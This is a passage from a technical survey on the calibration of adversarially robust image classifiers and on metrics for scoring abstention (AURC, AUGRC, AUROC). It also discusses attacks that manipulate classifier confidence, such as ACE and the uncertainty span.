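Lowering every confidence score always reduces *o* and raises *u*. The last row has the lowest overconfidence of the three but an ECE of at least 0.22, so a fall in *o* alone is not evidence of better calibration.

Grabinski and colleagues write that both quantities should ideally be zero, which is a stricter goal than calibration. A network that is right on 70% of its predictions and gives each a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its *o* is 0.7. Other papers call a network overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. A robust network can be underconfident in that sense and still have fairly high confidence on its errors.

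### Robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones. They matched each of 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet) with a network of the same architecture trained without attacks. They recorded the networks' confidence on clean images, on images attacked with PGD, and on images attacked with Square, which was not used to train any of the networks.

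The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong. Under PGD, they were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. The robust networks were less confident overall and, under PGD, were still more confident when they were correct. The Square attack hardly changed their average confidences. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, the ordinary networks were less confident than on CIFAR-10, while the robust ones were about as confident as before. Grabinski and colleagues write that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

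Some of the differences in confidence within these pairs may come from the data or the training recipe rather than from adversarial training, because many of the robust networks were trained with extra data and none of their ordinary counterparts were. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but the robust versions of WideResNet-70-16, a very large architecture, reached up to 92.2%, compared with 87.9% for the ordinary version.

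Architecture also affects confidence. Two robust networks and their ordinary counterparts were much less confident than the rest on clean images. One pair limits the size of features and weights before the softmax, and the other combines three pre-trained networks. These networks were underconfident when right and comparably confident when wrong, so low confidence did not make them better calibrated. Two other design changes looked more promising. A robust network that downsamples its feature maps differently and another with learnable activation functions stayed confident in their correct predictions and had low confidence in their errors. Grabinski and colleagues call this a sparse basis for conclusions, and the advantage was marginal on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

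*RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, had already measured the ECE of a large set of robust CIFAR-10 networks on clean images. It also reports the temperature that minimizes each network's ECE, which shows the direction of the error. For most of the networks that temperature is below 1, so their confidence had to be raised to match their accuracy. Most ℓ∞-robust networks were thus significantly underconfident. Choosing the best temperature for each network reduced the gap in ECE between robust and ordinary networks but did not close it.

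The two studies are consistent if adversarial training lowers *o* and raises *u*. In the 85%-accurate example above, a robust network would fall between the second and third rows.

### An ECE table with impossible values

One table in the paper by Grabinski and colleagues seems to contradict this. It gives the average ECE of the CIFAR-10 networks as follows:

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
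| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The value of 0.67 can't be a standard ECE. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks average about 92% accuracy, which limits their ECE to about 0.08. A network that accurate could reach 0.67 only by being extremely underconfident, with an average confidence near 0.25, but the same paper finds that ordinary networks are highly confident.

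The paper defines ECE with an exponent *p*, which is 1 in the standard formula. Larger exponents give more weight to the biggest gaps, but *p* = 2 would raise the ceiling only to about 0.28. Neither the footnotes nor the appendix gives the exponent or the number of bins used for the table.

The values for ordinary networks look more like *o*, the average confidence on errors. They hardly differ between the three columns, although PGD reduces the accuracy of these networks from about 92% to less than 20%. A measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy should have changed a great deal. The text also cites a bar chart captioned "ECE" as evidence of lower overconfidence. An earlier workshop version by Grabinski and colleagues has a bar chart of overconfidence for the same networks, with the same axis ranges as the ECE chart.

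That explanation fits the robust networks less well. With ten classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.1. An average *o* of 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across networks, would require most of them to output close to uniform probabilities whenever they are wrong. It is unclear what the table measures, so its figures shouldn't be used as calibration errors. At most, they support the finding that robust networks are less confident in their mistakes.

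The corresponding CIFAR-100 table doesn't show a consistent advantage for robust networks. According to its caption, they have a significantly lower ECE on all samples, but under PGD their ECE is higher, at 0.23 against 0.22. Grabinski and colleagues warn against interpreting ECE there. When a network gets nearly every image wrong, its ECE is roughly its average confidence on errors, because the few correct predictions barely affect it.

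### Clean and attacked images need different confidences

No one seems to have published ECE on both clean and attacked images for AT and TRADES networks trained with the same recipe. Sournac and colleagues trained both under one protocol, but their benchmark measures how well confidence ranks predictions rather than whether it matches accuracy. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) also trained both the same way in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, and the accuracies they report are enough to put a lower limit on the calibration errors.

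Their CIFAR-10 networks use the ResNet-18 architecture and a budget of 8/255. AT has 82.5% clean accuracy and 48.8% under AutoAttack. TRADES with β = 6 has 83.0% and 50.1%. Because ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, it follows that

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}}+\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{attacked}}\;\ge\;\text{fall in accuracy}-\text{fall in average confidence}$$

Accuracy falls by about 0.34 for AT and 0.33 for TRADES. If an attack left average confidence unchanged, the two calibration errors would add up to at least 0.33 for either network. If it lowered average confidence by 0.10, they would add up to at least 0.23.

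Robust networks are trained to change their outputs as little as possible under attack, which makes the problem hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues compared the outputs of a robust and an ordinary ResNet-18 before and after a 10-step PGD attack. The robust network's probabilities changed much less, even when the attack succeeded. The inequality shows that this consistency conflicts with good calibration whenever the attack causes many errors, although Wu and colleagues present both as desirable. If the TRADES network had an average confidence of 0.65 both with and without the attack, it would be underconfident by 0.18 on clean images and overconfident by 0.15 on attacked ones.

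TRADES networks in particular may be underconfident. The consistency penalty gives a reason to expect this, as in the two-class margin example, and the *RobustBench* temperatures make it plausible for clean images. But those temperatures cover many training methods at once, and it is still unknown whether TRADES is more underconfident than AT when everything else is equal, or by how much.

### What temperature scaling repairs

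Temperature scaling divides every logit by *T*, which lowers all confidences if *T* is above 1 and raises them if *T* is below 1. To calibrate a network, practitioners usually choose *T* using images held back from training.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can correct confidence that is too low throughout or too high throughout, but not a mix of the two. In the three-bin example, a temperature below 1 would raise confidence in the first two bins, where it is too low, but also in the third, where it is already too high.

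A single temperature can also fail to calibrate clean and attacked images together. In a two-class problem, a network might give every clean image a confidence of 0.70 and get 85% of them right, but give every attacked image a confidence of 0.60 and get 60% right. Its ECE is then 0.15 on clean images, where it is underconfident, and 0 on attacked ones. A temperature of 0.49 raises the clean confidence to 0.85, which reduces the clean ECE to 0, but it also raises the attacked confidence to about 0.70, which increases the attacked ECE to 0.10. A separate temperature for attacked images would solve this only if the system knew which images had been attacked.

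The formula for confidence shows why temperature scaling can reorder images only when there are more than two classes. If *m*<sub>j</sub> is the difference between the highest logit and that of rival class *j*, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-m_j/T}}$$

With two classes, the sum has one term, so the image with the larger difference has the higher confidence at every temperature. With ten classes, the sum has nine terms, and lowering *T* shrinks the terms for distant competing classes faster than the term for the nearest one. An image with one close competing class can then go from higher to lower confidence than an image with many moderately distant ones.

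Temperature scaling can reverse the order of two images ranked by confidence. At *T* = 1, an image with one rival class whose logit is 1.5 below the top logit has a confidence of 0.82, and an image with nine rivals 3.5 below has a confidence of 0.79. Robust networks usually need a temperature below 1, and at *T* = 0.5 the two confidences become 0.95 and 0.99. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling hardly affects the overall ranking, but their result comes from CIFAR-100 networks that were not under attack.

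Extreme temperatures can also make a network look robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), one set of two-class text classifiers had an average confidence of 50.00007% on clean text and 50.00004% on attacked text, and another had 99.98% and 99.95%. When confidence is near 50%, the loss barely changes from one input to another, and when it is near 100%, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, as it does for image networks with very large logits. Either case gives little information to attacks that follow the loss or its gradient, although the predicted labels are just as easy to change as before.

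### Hard labels and robust overfitting

Temperature scaling adjusts a network after training, but another approach is to change the labels that push its confidence up during training. AT normally uses a one-hot label, which gives probability 1 to the true class and 0 to all others, even when an attack has made the image look like something else. Wu and colleagues argue that such labels are too confident for attacked images. The network memorizes them, which contributes to robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training.

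Ordinary label smoothing takes a little probability from the true class and shares it equally among the others. A picture of a truck then gets as much probability for "frog" as for "car". Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), the method Wu and colleagues propose, makes the label depend on the image:

1. A second copy of the network, called the teacher, keeps a running average of the weights during training. After each update, it retains 99.5% of its old weights and takes 0.5% from the current ones.
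2. The teacher's logits for the clean image are divided by a temperature above 1. On CIFAR-10, this temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, so that the labels become more specific as the teacher improves.
3. The new label mixes the teacher's probabilities, with weight λ, and the one-hot label, with weight 1 − λ. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95.
4. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, λ is reduced by the difference between that class's probability and the true one's.

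The last step lowers λ so that the true class has the highest probability in the new label. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the teacher gives an image of a ship a probability of 0.2 for "ship" and 0.6 for "truck". Without the last step, the new label would be 0.24 for "ship" and 0.57 for "truck", so training would teach the wrong answer. Lowering λ to 0.55 changes the label to 0.56 for "ship" and 0.33 for "truck". ADR uses the new label both to create the attack and to train on the attacked image.

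The table gives ResNet-18 accuracies in per cent. "Best" is the version with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, and "final" is the one at the end of training.

| Dataset and method | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AT | 48.8 | 43.2 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, AT with ADR | 50.4 | 47.2 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 82.4 |
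| CIFAR-10, TRADES with ADR | 51.0 | 50.4 | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100, AT | 25.0 | 19.7 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100, AT with ADR | 26.9 | 24.2 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.7 | 23.8 | 56.4 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES with ADR | 26.4 | 25.2 | 56.5 | 54.4 |

Softer labels help adversarial training most at the end of training, adding 4.0 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.6 points at the best checkpoint. They reduce robust overfitting but do not eliminate it.

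Even without ADR, TRADES loses only 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6 for AT. One plausible reason is that its target for an attacked image is the network's own output on the clean image, which is already soft, rather than a one-hot label. If so, the soft targets that make TRADES networks less confident also reduce their overfitting.

These are gains in accuracy, and they don't show that ADR improves calibration. Wu and colleagues describe robust networks as well calibrated, but they analyze the outputs using histograms of entropy. These show that a robust ResNet-18 tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, and that after training on CIFAR-10 it gives nearly random answers to images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are mostly different. A network could do both and still be underconfident on the images it was trained to recognize. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that too much label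 smoothing makes classes harder to tell apart and can cause gradient masking.

### Images that are easy to attack

Other evidence links robustness and calibration within a single ordinary network. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured how far, in the ℓ2 norm, an attack had to move each clean test image to change its predicted label. They sorted the images by this distance into ten equal groups and computed each group's ECE on the unperturbed images. Their networks had accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet.

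Both accuracy and confidence rose with the distance, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for images that were easy to attack, while the ECE was close to zero for those hardest to attack. This makes sense if easily attacked images lie near the decision boundary, where an ordinary network is often more confident than it should be. ImageNet was a partial exception, because predictions on its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that this may be because its larger training set reduces overfitting.

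They used the pattern to decide how much to soften each label. Their method, AR-AdaLS, sorts the training and validation images into groups by how easy they are to attack. After each epoch, it compares confidence with accuracy in each validation group and adjusts the probability *q* that the labels in the matching training group give to the true class:

$$q_{\text{new}}=q_{\text{old}}-\alpha\,(\text{confidence}-\text{accuracy})$$

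With α = 0.1, AR-AdaLS would lower *q* by 0.02 for a group with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. If confidence were below accuracy, it would raise *q* instead, up to a maximum of 1. Ordinary label smoothing with one fixed setting can't correct in both directions. In tests by Qin and colleagues, AR-AdaLS improved calibration more than earlier forms of label smoothing, particularly on images with added noise, blur or weather effects.

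This method uses attacks only to sort the images and never trains the network on attacked ones, so the results don't show that adversarial training improves calibration. An ordinary network is overconfident near its decision boundary, and softer labels there correct this. Most of the robust networks in *RobustBench* are underconfident on clean images, so the same rule would often have to make their labels harder.

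## How abstention is scored: AURC, AUGRC and AUROC

How well a classifier abstains depends on how well its confidence score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Researchers measure this ranking in several ways, and the measures can order the same classifiers differently, partly because some also reward accuracy.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as test predictions are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident. The ten example predictions from the first section have errors at ranks 5, 8 and 10, so the selective risk is zero for the first four acceptances, and the rest of the curve runs as follows.

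| Accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

Selective risk can fall as coverage grows. It falls between 50% and 70% coverage because the added predictions are correct, so the error at rank 5 makes up a smaller share of the accepted predictions.

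The most direct use of the curve is to read off one point. Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within a limit. Here it is 70% for a limit of 15%, but only 40% for a limit of 10%. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports this measure as coverage under a fixed accuracy constraint. The measure suits users who know what error rate they can tolerate, but a small change in the limit can change the coverage a lot.

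The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages over all coverages instead. If *R*<sub>k</sub> is the error rate among the *k* most confident of *N* predictions, then

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

The example has an AURC of 0.128. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this formula and averages over the possible orders where scores are tied. Other papers compute the area slightly differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range, which would give 0.126 here. The difference is negligible for 10,000 test images but not for a small medical dataset.

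AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because even a perfect ordering includes the errors as coverage approaches 100%. The excess AURC (E-AURC) therefore subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering with the same number of errors. In the example, the perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.065, which leaves an E-AURC of 0.063.

AUROC for error detection is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven correct and three wrong predictions form 21 pairs, and the correct prediction scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. A score with no information about correctness would have an AUROC of 0.5.

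| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Coverage at a fixed risk | If at most 5% of accepted predictions may be wrong, how many inputs can the system handle? |
| AURC | What is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages? |
| E-AURC | How much of that average would a perfect ordering remove? |
| AUROC | How often does a correct prediction score higher than a wrong one? |
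| AUGRC | What share of all inputs does the system accept and get wrong, averaged over all coverages? |

### The weight of a few confident errors

AURC is the most common of these measures for comparing methods. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives excessive weight to a few confident errors. An error at rank *t* raises the selective risk at every later point on the curve, by 1/*k* when *k* predictions have been accepted. Its total contribution to AURC is

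$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

With 10,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 adds about 14 times as much as one at rank 5,000.

One comparison on CIFAR-10 was between DeepGamblers, which trains a network to produce its own abstention score, and a method that uses the entropy of predictions averaged over several runs with random units switched off. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC but a worse AURC, because of a few of the most confident of its 446 errors. A perfect ordering of 446 errors among 10,000 predictions has an AURC of 0.00101, and a single error at rank 1, the most confident prediction, adds 0.00098. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may amplify label noise.

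Traub and colleagues then compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with their own measure, AUGRC, changed the top three scores on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers' abstention score rose from eighth to third, and the averaged entropy fell from fifth to seventh. To check whether these changes were due to chance, the team repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set, and both rankings were stable. The difference between the rankings is therefore consistent, but that alone doesn't show which measure is better.

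AURC's weighting has some justification, because an error among the accepted predictions matters a great deal when a system accepts only its most confident 1%. But AURC gives such tiny coverages as much weight as the larger ones at which most systems would operate. Where some coverages are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the range.

AURC also treats all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that the same is true of any measure that depends only on the order of correct and wrong predictions. AUROC and the usual form of AUGRC have this limitation too, although AUGRC also works with other error functions.

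### AUGRC and its two parts

AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, as in the last column of the table above. An error at rank *t* adds (*N* − *t* + 1)/*N*² to the area, so an error on the most confident input counts only about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

A short argument with two randomly drawn images connects AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC. Averaging over all coverages is the same as drawing one image at random and setting the threshold at its score. AUGRC is therefore the probability that another random image, A, is wrong and scores higher than the threshold image, B. This can happen in two ways:

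- A is wrong and B is correct, with probability acc × (1 − acc). A then scores higher with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − acc)². By symmetry, A scores higher half the time.

Adding the two gives

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\underbrace{(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot\mathrm{acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{acc})}_{\text{ranking part}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2}_{\text{accuracy part}}$$

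(Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random samples are both errors, or that one is an error and scores higher than the other. That probability is twice the value of their formula, because either image could be A.)

For the ten predictions, the ranking part is 4/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.040 and the accuracy part is 0.045, which add up to 0.085. Averaging the ten values in the table's last column gives 0.100 instead, because it approximates the curve in only ten steps. The area under straight lines joining the points is exactly 0.085. With thousands of images, the two methods agree.

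The formula implies that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. This is not guaranteed for AURC. Ten predictions with errors at ranks 4, 9 and 10 have an AURC of 0.141, while ten with errors at ranks 6, 7 and 10 have an AURC of 0.122, even though both sets have the same accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC.

### Two classifiers, two winners

Suppose two classifiers each label 20 images and rank the labels from most to least confident. Classifier A makes three errors, at ranks 5, 19 and 20. Classifier B makes six, at rank 14 and ranks 16 to 20. A is more accurate, but B's ranking separates errors from correct labels almost perfectly.

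| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 70% | A |
| AUROC | 0.745 | 0.988 | B |
| AURC | 0.083 | 0.061 | B |
| E-AURC | 0.068 | 0.004 | B |
| AUGRC | 0.044 | 0.048 | A |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 20% | 65% | B |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 90% | 75% | A |

A's error at rank 5 accounts for nearly all of its AURC. The same error adds 3.25 hundredths to A's AUGRC, but the accuracy part of A's AUGRC is only 1.1 hundredths, compared with 4.5 for B. The choice between A and B depends on how many errors the user can tolerate. With a limit of 5%, A must stop before its one confident error, while with a limit of 10% it can include that error and continue to 90% coverage.

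### Comparing networks with different accuracies

At 50% accuracy, a common level for robust networks under attack on CIFAR-10, the part of AUGRC that depends only on accuracy is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, or 12.5 points. This is the lowest AUGRC that any confidence score can reach, while an uninformative score gives 25 points. An AUROC of 0.75 gives 18.75 points, two thirds of which come from accuracy alone.

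Near 50% accuracy, a one-point change in accuracy changes AUGRC by about 0.5 points, and a 0.01 change in AUROC changes it by 0.25 points. If a group of networks differs by six points in robust accuracy and by 0.02 in AUROC, the accuracy difference changes AUGRC by about 3 points and the AUROC difference by only 0.5, so ordering the networks by AUGRC would mostly repeat their order by robust accuracy. Sournac and colleagues plot average AUGRC as "uncertainty" against average accuracy, so the uncertainty axis of their chart also partly measures accuracy.

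AUROC isn't comparable between networks, even though it leaves out accuracy, because each network is scored on a different set of errors. Suppose a better classifier gives the ten example images the same confidences but gets the last one right. It makes two errors instead of three at full coverage and is no worse at any other coverage. AURC improves from 0.128 to 0.118 and AUGRC from 0.085 to 0.080, but AUROC worsens from 0.81 to 0.63 because the corrected error was the easiest one to detect. Conversely, an attack can raise AUROC by adding errors with low confidence.

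E-AURC doesn't solve this problem either. For a large test set, a perfect ordering has an AURC of (1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc), while an uninformative score has an AURC of 1 − acc. The E-AURC of an uninformative score is the difference, −acc × ln(acc), which is 0.049 at 95% accuracy and 0.347 at 50%, even though the ranking is equally useless in both cases. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) divides E-AURC by the difference in AURC between random and perfect ordering, so that every uninformative score gets 1. The rescaled measure still weights confident errors heavily, as AURC does.

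A comparison of networks with different accuracies should therefore report accuracy, AUROC, AUGRC and the coverage at a risk level that matters for the application.

### Why calibration need not close the gap

Rabanser and Papernot study the gap between the selective accuracy of a perfect ordering and that of a real classifier at each coverage *c*. A perfect ordering ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, so its selective accuracy is 1 while *c* is at most acc, and acc/*c* after that. In the ten-prediction example, the gap at 70% coverage is 1 − 6/7 = 0.14. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives E-AURC.

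They trace the gap to five sources: ambiguous labels, a classifier weaker than the best possible one, poor ranking, the limited size of the test set, and a remaining group that includes imperfect training and changes in the data. Only the first is unavoidable. For example, if every prediction has a 70% chance of being correct and nothing distinguishes the images, no score can rank all the errors last, but the perfect ordering still does because it is constructed after checking which predictions were wrong.

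Their theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of the first three sources. As printed, this can fail. For example, a classifier might always predict class 1 in a two-class problem where that class has a true probability of 0.3 for every image. Their formulas then give 0.3 for ambiguity and zero for both classifier weakness and ranking, but the gap at 30% coverage is 0.7. The theorem holds if classifier weakness means the shortfall from the best possible accuracy, as the text describes it. That shortfall is 0.4 here. But ambiguity and weakness then add up to the entire selective risk, so the bound would hold even without the ranking term. The theorem is more useful as a list of causes than as an exact division of the gap.

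The argument about calibration doesn't depend on this theorem. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order, such as subtracting 0.15 from each, leaves the gap unchanged. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all predictions in a bin the same confidence, so the system must choose among them at random.

To find out whether a network's confidence misses useful information, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, this predictor gained little over the network's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, it gained substantially over softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but little over an ensemble of five networks, which had apparently already used most of the available information. None of these networks was adversarially trained, and Rabanser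 and Papernot tested them on corruptions and a change of hospital, not on attacks.

### Estimating AURC, and its link to calibration

A test set gives only an estimate of the AURC on all possible images. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that the true AURC is a weighted average of the loss:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-G(x))\cdot\ell(x)\big]$$

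Here *G*(*x*) is the share of images whose confidence is no higher than that of *x*, and ℓ(*x*) is the loss, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The weights average 1, but they rise from 0.69 at the median confidence to 4.6 at the start of the top 1%, and grow without limit beyond that. This restates the objection of Traub and colleagues.

The standard estimate replaces each weight with a sum of fractions that depends on the prediction's rank. Zhou and colleagues also derive a simpler estimate, which puts the rank directly into the logarithm and gives slightly lower values. For the most confident of ten predictions, the weight is 2.93 in the standard estimate and 2.40 in the simpler one. Both estimates are generally biased for small samples but converge to the true AURC as the test set grows.

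*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) connects this to calibration. If a score perfectly separates correct predictions from wrong ones, one can build a classifier whose calibration error is no higher than the original's. The new classifier gives accepted predictions a confidence of 1 and spreads the probability of rejected ones evenly over all classes. However, good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking.

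The same paper argues that the order among very confident predictions usually means little. It proposes a training loss whose weight stops increasing above a chosen confidence level, so if that level is the median, the weight levels off at 1.39. Networks trained with this loss had competitive calibration, but the loss is meant to improve calibration, so this is not evidence of better abstention.

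### Softmax maximum, margin or entropy

All these measures also depend on the choice of confidence score, which is usually the largest softmax probability, the margin between the two largest probabilities, or the negative entropy. With two classes, all three scores rank images in the same order, because each rises with the larger probability, but with ten classes they can disagree. Suppose image 1 has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and zero for the rest, while image 2 has 0.65 for one class and the remaining 0.35 spread evenly over the other nine. Image 2 has the larger top probability and the larger margin, but image 1 has the higher negative entropy.

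| Score | Image 1 | Image 2 | Accepted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.60 | 0.65 | image 2 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.61 | image 2 |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.67 | 1.42 | image 1 |

Traub and colleagues found little difference between using the largest probability and using entropy. The largest probability gave an AUGRC of 4.80 points on wildlife photographs and 5.46 on CIFAR-100, while entropy gave 4.82 and 5.64. Using the largest logit, without the softmax, was clearly worse on the wildlife photographs, at 6.03 points. It was slightly better than both when networks trained on CIFAR-10 also had to reject images from CIFAR-100, with 16.3 points against 16.6 for the largest probability and 16.5 for entropy.

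Those images were clean, and the choice could matter more under attack. An attack that stops at the boundary between two classes may leave each with a probability of about 0.5. The margin is then close to zero, the lowest possible confidence, but the entropy is only 0.69, against a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. A system that uses entropy, as Sournac and colleagues do, would accept such an image before image 2, while one that uses the margin would reject it first.

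## Attacks on the confidence score, and training with rejection

An attacker can defeat a selective classifier without changing any of its predicted labels. Lowering the confidence of correct predictions makes the system reject them, and raising the confidence of wrong ones makes it accept them. If the attacker reorders the ten example predictions so that the three wrong ones have the highest confidence, accuracy is still 70%, but AURC rises from 0.128 to 0.629. A system that accepts only its three most confident predictions then gets all three wrong.

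### Attacks that leave the label alone

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack of this kind called ACE (attack on confidence estimation). ACE computes how each colour value in the image affects the network's confidence in its predicted label. It then shifts the values in the direction that lowers this confidence if the prediction is correct, or raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the shift changes the predicted label, ACE tries a smaller one, and if every shift it tries changes the label, it returns the original image.

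ACE needs much smaller perturbations than an ordinary attack because it doesn't have to push an image across a decision boundary. It succeeds in part as soon as the network is more confident in one wrong prediction than in one correct one. In one example, EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet network, became more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was a tank. Under the strongest attack Galil and El-Yaniv tried on this network, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong.

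Other ways of measuring confidence were vulnerable too, including averages over several networks and SelectiveNet, a network trained with its own rejection output. On SelectiveNet, attacking the softmax confidence did more damage than attacking the rejection output. An attacker without access to the network's weights can use gradients from a group of other networks instead. But ACE requires the true label of every image, because the label determines the direction of the step.

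All of this concerns ordinarily trained networks. Adversarial training might help, since it trains a network to change its outputs as little as possible under attack.

### The uncertainty span of robust networks

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 robust networks from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Their attacker doesn't know the true labels and simply tries to move the entropy of the output as far as possible in both directions. The distance between the two extremes is the uncertainty span:

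$$\mathrm{US}(x)=H\big(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big)-H\big(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big)$$

Here *H* is the entropy, δ<sup>↑</sup> is the perturbation meant to raise it and δ<sup>↓</sup> is the one meant to lower it. If an attacker can move an image's entropy anywhere between 0.3 and 1.1, the image's span is 0.8. The largest possible span is 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with 1,000. The span covers many specific attacks, because an attacker who raises the confidence of some images and lowers that of others can't move any image's entropy beyond either end of its range.

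The theoretical argument covers two classes, A and B. Let *z* be the true probability of A for some image, α the probability the network gives it, and β the amount by which an attack can lower the probability of the true class. Ordinary training with unlimited data leads to α = *z*. Adversarial training minimizes

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and the minimum is at α = *z* − β(2*z* − 1), which can be rewritten as

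$$\alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)\big(z-\tfrac12\big)$$

The network's output moves towards ½, and a stronger attack moves it further. With *z* = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network outputs 0.74. This is another reason to expect robust networks to be underconfident.

Ledda and colleagues infer that such a network resists both kinds of attack. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training keeps more images from reaching it. An attacker who wants to make the network very confident has to start from a higher entropy, and so has to lower it by more.

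The boundary argument is the more convincing of the two. A high starting entropy makes a given low value harder to reach, but it also leaves more room for the entropy to fall, so it doesn't imply a small span. The derivation also treats β as a constant, although an attack can't raise a probability of 0.95 by 0.2. Ledda and colleagues describe the theory as a compass, since it covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

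The experiments used 8,000 test images from each dataset and PGD with 150 steps, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To raise confidence, the attack increases the probability of the predicted class. To lower it, the attack pulls the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. The attack may not find the highest or lowest confidence possible within the budget, so the measured spans are lower bounds. The table gives the average span for six of the CIFAR-10 networks. In the last column, a positive value means the network is underconfident on clean images.

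| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average span | Signed calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, strong augmentation | 85.7 | 52.5 | 0.335 | 0.39 |
| WideResNet-28-10, IKL loss | 92.2 | 67.7 | 0.347 | 0.32 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3 | 71.1 | 0.368 | 0.27 |
| WideResNet-70-16, SCORE | 89.0 | 63.4 | 0.470 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, AT without extra data | 87.0 | 49.3 | 0.821 | 0.09 |
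| WideResNet-28-10, boundary-based training | 93.7 | 63.9 | 0.920 | 0.15 |

The networks with the highest robust accuracy tend to have small spans, but not consistently. The last network has slightly higher robust accuracy than the one trained with SCORE, yet its span is about twice as large. A ResNet-18 with only 52.5% robust accuracy has the smallest span in the table. One network outside the table had an even smaller span of 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark this value as unreliable because the architecture is known to mask its gradients.

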